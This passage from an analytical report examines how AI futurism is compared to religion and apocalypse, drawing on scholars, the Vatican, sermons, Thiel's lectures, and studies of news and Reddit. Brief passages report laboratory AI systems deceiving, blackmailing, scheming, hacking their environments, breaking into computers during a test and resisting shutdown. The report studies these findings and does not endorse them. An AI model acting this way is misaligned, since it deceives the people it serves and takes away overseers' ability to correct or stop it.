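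Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and that some events are hard to predict. Their answer makes the forecasting prediction harder to refute, because better AI tools would also improve human forecasts.

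Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that there are few real-world tasks in which AI can race past people as it does in chess. At the end of 2026, research mathematics looks like one of them. They had said in advance that a breakthrough should not count against their thesis, which is that AI's effects on society will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. That is consistent, but it limits what the thesis can refute. Its core, which they call "almost tautological", concerns slow adoption, so it cannot show that nobody will build a superhuman machine.

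Their position on self-improvement has shifted more. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began improving itself, and that researchers were nowhere close to this. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, among other things. In their first test, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. This fits Epoch AI's finding that models do worst on open-ended work. But Amodei wrote in January 2026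 that AI might be one or two years from building its successors autonomously, so the two sides now disagree about something they can measure.

Kapoor and colleagues also notice that some of the industry's fiercest critics share its leaders' assumption that superintelligence would be all-powerful. Those critics concentrate on slowing the technology down and neglect the institutions that could absorb it. This criticism helps counter the image of AI as a god, but it rests on the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it. That claim is incomplete, because a system that broke into other computers during a test would do damage before anybody had adopted it.

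People on both sides of the debate object to the word "normal". In the reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. The education writer Audrey Watters doesn't admire AI, but she also resists the label in her talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). Calling a technology normal can make it seem like something people have to accept.

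### An apocalypse made of computers

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has argued since 2006 that robotics and AI carry Christian hopes in secular form. He calls the pattern "Apocalyptic AI" and finds it in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and of Kurzweil. Both describe an inevitable acceleration in computing that eventually lets humans move their minds into machine bodies, bring back the dead as simulations and see machine intelligence spread through the universe. Geraci traces the idea of a sudden break in history, followed by life in perfected bodies, from ancient Jewish writings through Christianity to American Protestantism. He thinks the idea survives in America even among people who have left the churches.

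The anthropologist Beth Singler has looked for such ideas among ordinary users, including in social media posts about being "blessed by the algorithm". Cheres and colleagues draw on her work and list many parallels of their own. The table combines their parallels with Geraci's. It also shows where each parallel weakens, which is this report's inference.

| | Apocalyptic religion | AI futurism | Where the likeness weakens |
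|---|---|---|---|
| End of the age | God ends the present order | The Singularity, beyond which nobody can predict | Forecasters point to trends that others can measure |
| Salvation | Eternal life | Cures for disease, or minds copied into machines | Some of the cures can be tested now |
| The dead | Resurrection | Computer simulations of dead people | A simulation may not be the same person |
| A chosen few | The faithful | Those who build the machine or merge with it | Many versions promise the benefits to everyone |
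| Judgement | Punishment of the wicked | "Roko's Basilisk", a future AI that tortures those who did not help to create it | It is a thought experiment |

The apocalyptic pattern fits Kurzweil better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares. For believers, the apocalypse ends well because God saves the faithful. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a catastrophe in which nobody is saved and calls on governments to prevent it through prohibition, which believers in a divine plan don't usually do.

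Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that when others in the tech industry talk about building "one true AI", it is "almost as if they think they're creating God or something". *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* notes that he was promoting his own company's AI at the time.

None of this shows that the forecasts are false, and Geraci does not claim it does. He declines to take sides on whether the religious or the technological promise of immortality is true. A forecast can resemble a religious prophecy and still have good evidence behind it. For example, warnings about nuclear war describe a fiery end of the age, but the physics of the bomb is sound.

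The likeness does affect how much weight the prediction deserves on its own. By Bayes' rule, hearing a prediction should multiply the odds that it is true by a ratio:

probability that people would make the prediction if it were true ÷ probability that they would make it if it were false

Geraci mentions a theory that people seek from gods what they cannot get from one another, such as immortality, and turn to science when religion no longer convinces them. He grants that nobody can prove this. If it is right, and people would predict a saviour machine whether or not one was coming, then the prediction is almost no evidence either way. Its resemblance to religion is therefore not, by itself, a reason to think such a machine less likely.

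The failure of every past prediction of the end of the world gives sceptics only weak evidence about AI. Nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction, and the track record depends on whether AI is grouped with prophecies or with technologies such as nuclear weapons. How forecasters respond when a date slips is more informative. In October 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he said it could be as little as one or two years away. His earliest date had moved back slightly, but both statements allowed for much longer, and the models had improved a great deal in between. The comparison with failed prophecy would be much more damaging if forecasters kept postponing the date without becoming less confident, even as progress stalled.

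### The charge that AI safety is a cult

Opponents of AI regulation use the religious comparison to dismiss safety research. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen described the AI risk movement as a cult and asked what testable hypothesis it had. His own title presents AI as a saviour. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, has likened AI doomerism to an apocalyptic religion. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article about effective altruists in Washington, reports that some observers think the movement has become "a cult obsessed with the coming AI doomsday".

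Sacks also said in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, according to Fortune (2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or moratoriums and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. The funding is a fair subject for scrutiny, but it does not establish that the distrust is artificial, because people could distrust AI for their own reasons, such as worry about their jobs. Two months later, Sacks warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, Fortune (2026) reported.

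In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei explained why his company seldom talked about AI's benefits. He was often put off by public figures who spoke as if it were their mission to bring about the new world "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see companies as unilaterally shaping the world, or "to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms". He also worried that science-fiction talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take claims about AI less seriously, even if the technologies are possible.

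Fifteen months later, Amodei applied the same rule to fear in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He uses "doomerism" to mean any quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risks, not just the belief that doom is inevitable. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. A backlash followed, and by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions. Amodei uses some of the same style himself, calling the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" and ending with an appeal to "our spirit and our soul".

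His account of the backlash is plausible, but he supports it only with the sequence of events. He also writes that AI offers trillions of dollars a year, which makes even simple restraints hard to pass, and that would be enough to explain much of the political change. The United States also changed governments in January 2025, which is another possible cause. He says in a footnote that the public, unlike policymakers, still seems very concerned about AI risks, so if religious language discredited the subject, it apparently did so more among officials than among voters.

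Safety researchers and their allies answer the cult charge partly by objecting to labels that let a speaker skip the argument. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz welcomes much of Amodei's essay but objects that "doomerism" works as a slur. Bender makes a similar complaint from the other side in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), where she says that boosters call critics of AI "denialists" in order to dismiss them out of hand.

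Another answer is to look at how particular people behave. Sacks made his accusation against Anthropic in response to an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark about his fears of AI. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* says that the essay, which its reporter had heard Clark deliver as a speech, seemed a genuine account of a technologist's reservations. It adds that a sophisticated strategy would probably not involve making an enemy of the federal government.

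The best answer to Andreessen's question about testable hypotheses is the laboratory evidence. Amodei reports that AI systems have shown deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating by hacking their software environments. Other researchers can try to reproduce such results whatever they believe about the end of the world. The experiments do not support every claim in the field, however. Amodei himself complains that people who think training will inevitably make AI seek power have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. A critic can reasonably accept the experiments and reject the certainty of doom, but using the word "cult" makes that position harder to take.

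Researchers could test whether religious language discredits safety research by presenting the same laboratory result in two versions, one in technical terms and one that refers to gods or the end of the world. Randomly chosen readers would say how much they trust the scientists and whether governments should fund more of the work. Legislative staff would be especially useful participants, since Amodei's story is mainly about policymakers. The most informative answers would come from readers who had no settled view beforehand, because committed opponents have other reasons to call the field a cult.

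## What religious leaders and believers object to

Many religious leaders object that some people really are putting AI in God's place. This differs from the observation by scholars such as Geraci that talk of god-like AI resembles religion. The leaders call it idolatry, the worship of something people have made. Their charge is about how people treat AI, not how powerful AI will become, so believers who agree that worshipping AI is wrong still disagree about whether governments should restrict it.

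### The idolatry argument

A detailed Catholic version appears in the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that two Vatican offices issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis. The argument has five steps:

1. As society drifts away from God, some people turn to AI for meaning or fulfilment.
2. Only communion with God can truly satisfy those longings.
3. AI is a human product. People design it, train it on material that people made, and keep it running with their labour.
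4. Scripture forbids people to put something they have made in God's place.
5. People who treat AI as a being greater than themselves are therefore worshipping humanity, and they end up enslaved to their own work.

The note also gives a reason AI might tempt people more than older idols did. Psalm 115 mocks statues that have mouths but do not speak, whereas AI speaks, "or at least gives the illusion of doing so".

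Steps two and four will persuade only people who already accept the scriptures behind them. Jews share several of those scriptures, including Exodus and the Psalms, and Islam condemns a closely related offence, *shirk*, which means associating anything else with God. The third step is factual, and it would remain true even if machines went on to design better machines, as Good predicted, because people would still have made the first ones. The Vatican's phrase "a pale reflection of humanity" is harder to defend now that AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But the argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, since people have always built things stronger than themselves, such as cranes, without having to worship them.

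The argument against worshipping AI would hold even if AI had an inner life. In May 2026 Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican about internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, and grief", according to Mind Matters (2026). He said he did not know what this means. If such states turned out to be real feelings, the comparison with lifeless statues would fail, but Christian teaching would still forbid worshipping AI because it forbids the worship of living creatures too.

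The fifth step may interest people who don't believe in God. Uyar has much the same worry, without the theology, about a society that hands its decisions to a machine it thinks is infallible.

It is unclear how many people are guilty of idolatry in this sense. Levandowski's church fits the description exactly, and some people in San Francisco may too. An AI company's chief executive told *The New York Times* in May 2026 that people there say they want to build a "machine God" and are "not saying that ironically or in jest", according to Creative Good (2026). Father Paolo Benanti, who advised the pope on AI, wrote that "a new priesthood has emerged in Silicon Valley", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pope's encyclical injects religion into AI debate* (2026). Hogarth, however, used "God-like" as a warning rather than an expression of worship, so the idolatry argument gives him no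 reason to change his forecast.

### How the Vatican gets from idolatry to regulation

The Vatican forbids worshipping machines, but its political position rests on a second idea, that only a human person can be morally responsible. *Antiqua et nova* quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". If a machine cannot be responsible for a decision, some person must be, and the public needs a way to find out who.

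The Vatican asked for regulators to watch for excessive surveillance and repeated Francis's call to ban weapons that choose and strike targets without a human decision. It also said that existential risk "demands serious attention". Its reasoning started from weapons, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to pursue its own aims. The Vatican observed that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines that destroy on a large scale. It considered misuse by malicious people the more pressing danger.

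Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, has gone further. His first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), is about AI. He launched it on 25 May 2026 with Olah among the speakers, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) article *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. He compares some technological ambition to the Tower of Babel, a project that "aspires to reach heaven without God's blessing" and sacrifices human dignity for efficiency. Babel suits his purpose better than the golden calf would because it directs attention to the companies building AI rather than to its worshippers.

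The encyclical called for robust regulation and a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). On 28 September 2026, a reporter on the papal plane asked Pope Leo about catastrophic risks. President Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". Leo answered that people should take the experts' concerns seriously, but said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. He wanted to make sure that AI never reaches a point where it could destroy humanity, the Austrian Catholic agency Kathpress reported in *Papst wegen KI "nicht in Panik"*. This position is closer to AI safety researchers' fear of losing control than the Vatican's was in early 2025.

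Leo still has the older fear of people using machines to rule others, and he expressed it in a speech to Catholic legislators in August 2026. He told them that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI risked becoming a tool of "economic colonialism", according to *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026).

On 30 October the Pope told a meeting of AI researchers at the Vatican that the ethical principles are already known. He thought the world lacked international institutions to apply them, with independent oversight and remedies for people whom AI harms. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) reports that he also called machines tools, not persons, and opposed giving them legal status or life-or-death decisions. A secular regulator could adopt all of these positions without appealing to religion.

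### The Book of Revelation in American churches

Some American preachers use the same language much more literally, describing AI as an enemy. Higgins (2026), in *AI Has a God Problem Stretching From the Vatican to the Baptist Pulpit*, describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson began with the Book of Revelation, the New Testament's prophecy of the end of the world, and told his congregation that "AI wants to be God".

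In the Vatican's view, people sin by turning a tool into an idol, while Hutchinson attributes the ambition to the machine. Both draw on Revelation 13:15, in which an image of a beast receives breath and speaks, and those who refuse to worship it die. The Vatican refers readers to the verse when it notes that AI can "speak", using it to explain a temptation without giving a timetable for the end of the world.

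Hutchinson preached about AI because his congregation of about 150 people kept asking him about it. He told Higgins that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had heard no greater anxiety, even about wars or the economy. He also described how secular warnings help him, because as more people predict doom, listeners conclude that "the preacher must have been right". Experts who warn about extinction in secular terms may therefore strengthen a religious reading they never intended. This is one pastor's impression of one small church, so we can't tell from it how common such sermons are.

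Others have reached larger audiences. In October 2026 Brandon Biggs, a YouTuber who says he foresaw the 2024 attempt on Trump's life, warned about superintelligence and an "AI metamorphosis", according to The Christian Post's *YouTuber who claims to have predicted Trump’s assassination attempt* (2026). The New Testament scholar N. T. Wright also warned about AI but dismissed speculation about the Antichrist as a "very American" concern. The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026) reports that he asked Christians not to surrender their God-given responsibility to machines. Wright is an Anglican, but this argument is close to the Vatican's.

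Believers who see AI as a sign of the end times may conclude that laws cannot prevent what God has foretold, and that they should repent instead. But they may also organise against AI, as people often do when they think they face an evil power. Higgins reports the view that frightened congregations will look to their churches for a way to press their demands, and he calls this a new political risk for AI companies.

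Other believers ask for limits on AI without appealing to prophecy. In a statement quoted in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology*, people of faith ask for useful tools but no uncontrollable superintelligence, as the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore does. *AI and Public Theology* itself goes further and suggests that an OpenAI model's resistance to shutdown in a test is the first sign of an "ego". The test gives little support for that, because a model trained to finish tasks may resist interruption without having a self.

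### The Antichrist as a campaigner for safety

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, uses the Antichrist to argue against restricting technology. He gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and *The Washington Post* obtained recordings. Thiel starts with a traditional picture of the Antichrist as a ruler over the whole world. He reasons that people would accept such a ruler only if they were terrified of something worse, such as nuclear war or runaway AI. The Antichrist would therefore talk constantly about catastrophe and promise "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Paul's letters. In his view, people who want a world authority to halt dangerous technology are preparing the way for the Antichrist. Thiel named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the type he had in mind.

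Part of this argument doesn't depend on religion. Governments do use fear to justify emergency powers, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need inspectors with considerable authority. But the argument is too broad, because it would apply equally to treaties on nuclear weapons. It also leaves out the danger Leo described to the legislators, that a tyrant could use AI itself rather than the fear of it. Leo and Thiel disagree most sharply over international institutions. Leo thinks the lack of them is the most urgent problem, while Thiel fears that they will become tyrannical.

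Thiel's critics think his influence makes the lectures important. Angus (2026), in *Peter Thiel Meets the Antichrist*, writes that sixteen men Thiel had picked moved into the Trump administration. Angus is openly hostile to Thiel. Even if the number is right, it does not show that any of the men share Thiel's theology.

Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder, reaches a similar policy position without invoking the Antichrist. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with human lives, and several industry leaders called for a slowdown. Lonsdale replied on social media that the leaders had a great responsibility but that there was no need to panic. Bianews' *针对AI末日论引发的恐慌，Palantir联合创始人公开回应“世界会好好的* (2026) reports his post and notes that his view matches Trump's. Palantir sells AI software to governments and companies, so both founders also have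 a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown. Thiel may have been persuaded by the theology, or he may be using it to dramatize a view he would hold anyway.

### Believers who use AI

Many religious groups that condemn the worship of AI use it willingly. The company Longbeard built Magisterium AI to answer questions from Catholic teaching. Its head, Matthew Sanders, bought volumes from the Vatican to scan for the system. Deseret News' *Faith and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes Magisterium AI as an extraordinarily advanced librarian. At a forum in Rome in November 2025, about half the participants chose a workshop on building Catholic AI for evangelization. Sanders told the Catholic News Service at the forum that the faith involves more than "imparting truth", according to USCCB's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI*.

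Using AI as a librarian is consistent with the idolatry argument, because it treats the AI as a tool. The risk is that, through habit, a person who begins by asking it for the church's teaching on forgiveness could come to ask it for forgiveness, and the software would look the same in both cases.

*AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026), an opinion piece in The Christian Post, is more enthusiastic about AI because it holds that Christ, not AI, will have the last word. It asks how Christians can capture the technology for the glory of God. Confidence in God can thus make regulation seem less urgent, although Leo shares that confidence and wants more regulation.

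Buddhism has no creator God whose place a machine could take. In May 2026 the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked whether a Buddhist order's consecration of an "AI monk" was more than a marketing gimmick. *AI is changing religion and religions are trying to change AI* (Singler, 2026) lists the programme. Consecration brings AI into ritual, which a searchable library of doctrine does not. But the ceremony did not make the machine a god, because a monk follows a religious path and is not an object of worship.

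Other groups want to influence how companies build AI. Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, joined a multifaith coalition that signed a statement at the Vatican in October 2025. According to Kim's *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026), the statement set out five principles, including accuracy and transparency. Deseret News also mentions a plan by a Latter-day Saint apostle, a senior church leader, to test the "moral compass" of AI programs.

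### Surveys and political influence

Popes and pastors are poor guides to what ordinary believers think, and survey evidence is scarce. A poll by the research firm Barna found that American pastors were overwhelmingly concerned that AI could misinterpret the Bible, according to Mbah in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* (November 2026), but most did not want AI to avoid difficult theological questions altogether. These answers suggest that pastors think of AI more as an unreliable assistant than as a rival god. They do not show whether pastors want AI regulated.

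Religious leaders have had a clearer effect on campaigns than on laws. The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the Vatican's October 2026 meeting with the Pontifical Academy for Life, which gave a secular campaign for a prohibition a way to reach a church with more than a billion members. In December 2026 Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, framed fears of AI in biblical terms, according to The Christian Post's *Wes Moore Frames AI in Biblical Terms, Seminary Trustee Charged* (2026). A governor may choose such words because voters know them, so they are weak evidence that religion shaped his policy.

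Technology companies have talked with the Vatican since 2016 through the Minerva Dialogues, annual closed-door conferences in Rome. Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* cites the writer Elias Wachtel's suggestion that the talks also help the companies repair their reputation, so attending does not prove that they have been persuaded. According to an article in *The Times*, excerpted by the Oxford humanities centre TORCH in early 2026, Vatican warnings had so far had no impact on American technology leaders. After the encyclical came out, people at A.G.I. House, a San Francisco mansion, also expected it to have little effect, Creative Good reports. They wondered whether the Vatican might use AI to "create a New Jerusalem".

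No AI law is yet clearly the work of religious objectors. Such a law would be hard to identify because religious objectors often ask for the same things as secular experts. ABC News notes that American voters in both parties also have non-religious complaints about AI, such as data centres' use of farmland, water and electricity. A legislator who votes for stricter rules could be responding to any of these groups. A bill that gained votes after churches lobbied for it would be better evidence of religious influence, particularly if those votes came from members who had opposed similar rules.

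## How news, fiction and online forums portray advanced AI

Films and newspapers reach millions of people, far more than a sermon about AI does. Newspapers were imagining machine rulers almost as soon as engineers had built the first computers. Oxford University Press (2018) quotes reports from that time in which people sank to "degenerate serfs" or died out as "victims of their own brain products". People might also serve an "aristocracy of super-minds", which could mean clever machines or the clever people who owned them.

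The image of AI as a tyrant is old. How often people see AI portrayed as a tyrant, god or saviour is much harder to establish, because researchers have to decide what to count, and they have counted portrayals of AI as dangerous far more often than portrayals of it as divine.

### Fiction

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works. They identified four hopes in these works and paired each with a matching fear. They did not sort the works into gods, saviours and tyrants, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

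| Hope | Matching fear | Nearest popular image |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity | Saviour |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: people become redundant | Saviour |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to one another | Saviour, loosely |
| Dominance: AI gives some people power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people | Tyrant: people rule in the hope, the machine in the fear |

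None of the pairs needs a god. A machine could deliver any of these hopes without knowing everything or receiving worship.

In Cave and Dihal's scheme, control connects each hope to its corresponding fear. Dihal argues in a lecture that machines would need humanlike qualities to fulfil people's hopes, and that those same qualities would let them choose not to. A robot that took over all human work, for example, would have to act on its own judgement. The argument is weaker for simpler tools, since a program that predicts protein shapes may help to cure a disease without having any ability to refuse.

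The 2004 film *I, Robot* portrays AI as both saviour and tyrant. Its master computer, V.I.K.I., has the job of keeping people safe, but it concludes from their wars and pollution that they cannot be trusted with their own survival, and becomes the film's villain. A count of films by theme would have to include this one in both categories. Combining the two themes also makes a story's effect on its audience hard to guess, since a viewer could leave wanting both the robots and someone to restrain them.

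Beth Singler, an anthropologist of AI and religion, thinks fearful stories dominate fiction about AI. "The big problem with AI in fiction is dystopia," she says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, adding that most of the stories are written for and by young white men. This is her expert judgement rather than a count of stories, and even a complete count would leave out audience size. A single successful film may reach more people than hundreds of forgotten novels.

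### News

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) counted mentions of existential risk in news articles. They collected 42,853 English-language articles that mentioned AI or related terms, published by 168 outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to list the negative effects of AI in each article and sort them into categories.

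Of the 16,312 articles that described at least one negative effect of AI, 7.24% mentioned an existential risk. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, in 32.9%. Just under 3% of all the AI articles in the collection mentioned an existential risk.

Besides extinction, the category includes machines whose aims conflict with human interests and wars that follow a loss of control over AI. An article could qualify without mentioning a god or a machine ruler. The figure is also rough. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 summaries by hand, and after comparing the results with GPT-4o's, the team judged that the model had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so the sample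 leans towards free news.

Existential risk was most prominent in European and Middle Eastern outlets, at 9.0%, and least prominent in African ones. Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues (2025), in *AI Hype Through an African Lens*, offer a possible reason. They examined 724 articles from 26 African countries, from June 2022 to December 2023, and found 36% in technology sections and 19% in business sections. They describe the coverage as utilitarian, concerned with tools and solutions. (A technology reporter can still write about a saviour, so the section label is only a hint.)

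Outlets also differ by politics. In the 27-country sample, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles on negative effects from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning outlets. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked more closely at 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets. They give examples of right-leaning outlets writing about AI that might annihilate humankind or take control of civilisation. Left-leaning outlets' articles on AI safety tended to describe chatbots whose guardrails users could easily break. Both kinds of article fall under "system safety, failures and limitations", so the 20% of American articles in that category does not measure how often the press discusses extinction.

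News outlets may give more coverage to people ruling through AI than to AI ruling on its own. Malicious use of AI appeared in 43.1% of the right-leaning outlets' articles and 36.2% of the left-leaning ones'. Some right-leaning outlets feared that government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda", and some left-leaning ones feared the reverse. Malicious use also includes cyberattacks and ordinary disinformation, so the share of articles about people ruling through AI can be no higher than these percentages and is probably much lower.

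Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) instead drew their categories from the words themselves. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, they analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. Their software grouped words that people use in similar contexts, and the researchers then named each group. The five terms nearest the centre of the Twitter group they named "Existential Risk" are "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". "Utopia" appears among words for destruction, as one would expect from Cave and Dihal's pairs.

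One group from the newspapers, "Dystopia", is full of science fiction. The several dozen groups that Anthis and colleagues print contain nothing about gods, but they print only a selection, and a rare theme might not form its own group.

The word "god" came up in one of the 57 interviews with AI professionals. A salesperson said that technical staff at some companies had tried to build a "God bot", apparently meaning one that could handle anything. When someone at one bank typed that their laptop was broken, the bot replied that it didn't understand and gave them the IT department's phone number.

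Reporters seldom describe today's AI systems as having minds, let alone divine ones. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Human coders read the sentences in which a language model was the grammatical subject. Only 8.8% of the articles centred on language models described them as having humanlike thoughts, and none described them as having feelings. Phrases such as "AI said" became more common after ChatGPT appeared, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), but a reporter who quotes a chatbot may have no view on whether it has a mind.

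Close reading of fewer articles also suggests that press coverage of AI is fairly sober. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The articles discussed current uses more than speculative futures, and they were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. But the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

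Studies that include later coverage reach similar conclusions. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes reporting in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers up to September 2023 as more critical than people had assumed. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that societal and economic effects came up most often in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* lists existential risk as one of five fears in American coverage, along with disinformation, job losses, biased algorithms and environmental costs.

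The counts of how often coverage mentions existential risk stop in 2024, before the Statement on Superintelligence and Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. The share of coverage that mentions it could easily be higher now.

### Forums and social media

Cheres and colleagues set out to find religious language about AI, and they found plenty. They call the phenomenon "GPTheology", meaning that people treat ChatGPT and similar models as semi-divine oracles. They worked in four steps:

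1. They chose six Reddit communities, on the singularity, futurology, transhumanism, philosophy, AI and Christianity.
2. They searched for phrases on four themes (AI as god, AI as saviour, prophecy, and prayer or ritual). They took the 30 top-ranked posts for each theme with up to ten comments per post, which left 2,051 texts after cleaning.
3. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted the "religious or spiritual points" from each text and produced 7,857 short statements.
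4. Software repeatedly merged the most similar statements, and a language model wrote a summary of each merger. This produced 29 "trees", each with a general theme at its root and users' statements at its tips.

Some forum users hope to escape death by uploading their minds. Others have fed old messages from dead relatives into an AI so that they could talk to them again, and one called this "a blessing". A popular thread in the Christian community suggested that fusing human brains with AI could create the Antichrist. Many users were joking, or half joking. One stays polite to chatbots to be spared in the AI revolution, and another claimed to be "ready to serve the AI Goddess, even if it means death".

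A search for "AI god" was bound to return religious posts, so the sample cannot be used to estimate what share of all posts about AI are religious. To estimate that, someone would have to draw posts about AI at random from the same communities and count how many use religious language. The result would still describe only Reddit, and a community devoted to the singularity is unlikely to represent typical opinion.

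The method may also find religious meaning where there is none. The search phrases for prayer and ritual included "I talk to ChatGPT every day", "daily prompts" and "I ask AI for life advice", which plenty of people would write without thinking of religion. Cheres and colleagues then had the language model look for spiritual points in the results. They say that users' own religious words confirm that the idea of GPTheology arose organically, but this reasoning is circular because they had searched for such words.

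In *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) searched Twitter for people who said they had been "blessed by the algorithm" and found 181 tweets between September 2014 and October 2019, or about three a month. She writes that the phrase is not common by any measure.

Of the 181 tweets, the largest group, 54, simply announced a blessing. Another 33 were about gig work, such as driving for the ride-hailing company Lyft, 31 were about the success of something the user had posted, and 19 were about good recommendations. Explicitly religious elements, such as altars or praying-hands emojis, appeared in 26 tweets, counting those that combined two types. Only seven people in the same period said the algorithm had cursed them.

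The algorithms in these tweets have far less power than a superintelligence would. They decide which driver gets a fare and whose video gets viewers. But the people tweeting often depended on them for money and could not see how they worked, which may be why some wrote of "algorithm gods" who bless only a few. Lawrence's warning about who builds and controls the models fits this case better than Good's intelligence explosion, because a company runs the algorithm and could change it at any time.

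Scholars disagree about how much such phrases reveal. Singler argues that even parody and metaphor can influence belief and help new religious movements seem legitimate. In *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, Evolvi (2023) reads the article as evidence against the theory that modern life drives out enchantment, but 181 tweets are limited evidence for such a broad claim. In her reply to commentators, Singler grants that people often call a cake sinful or a friend an angel without thinking about theology, but maintains that the words still evoke older traditions.

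Pulsar, a company that analyses social media, counted 47,000 uses of "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" in online talk about AI and religion, and reports that these posts each drew nearly 15 times more engagement. Without the total number of posts about AI, it is unclear whether 47,000 is a lot. The engagement figure matters more because, if it is right, people see apocalyptic posts far more often than their number suggests. The god image looks rare outside such forums. *From tools to thieves* (2025) reports that when Americans supplied their own metaphors for AI, about 1% chose a god.

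### Whether coverage shapes opinion or follows it

Allaham and colleagues start from agenda-setting theory, which holds that heavy news coverage of an issue makes it seem more important to the public. They expect the effect to be strong for AI because ordinary people have little personal experience of it. That was a fair assumption in 2022, but it is weaker now that many people use chatbots and can compare the coverage with their own experience.

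Vicsek and colleagues are more cautious about media influence. They write that audiences rarely, if ever, simply adopt the frames they read, and that the effect depends on readers' education, values and experience of the subject. They also see journalists and policymakers as influencing each other. Officials read the leading newspapers, and reporters rely on governments and companies for leads.

Comparing coverage with opinion over time would not show whether coverage changes opinion. Coverage surged in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, but the launch also gave people direct experience of AI, so any change in opinion that year could have come from either. Similarly, readers of right-leaning outlets might learn about the risk of extinction from articles, or editors might run those articles because their readers already worry about it. Pulsar also finds that news emphasises the benefits of AI while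 social media focus on existential risk, which suggests that people online are not simply repeating the news.

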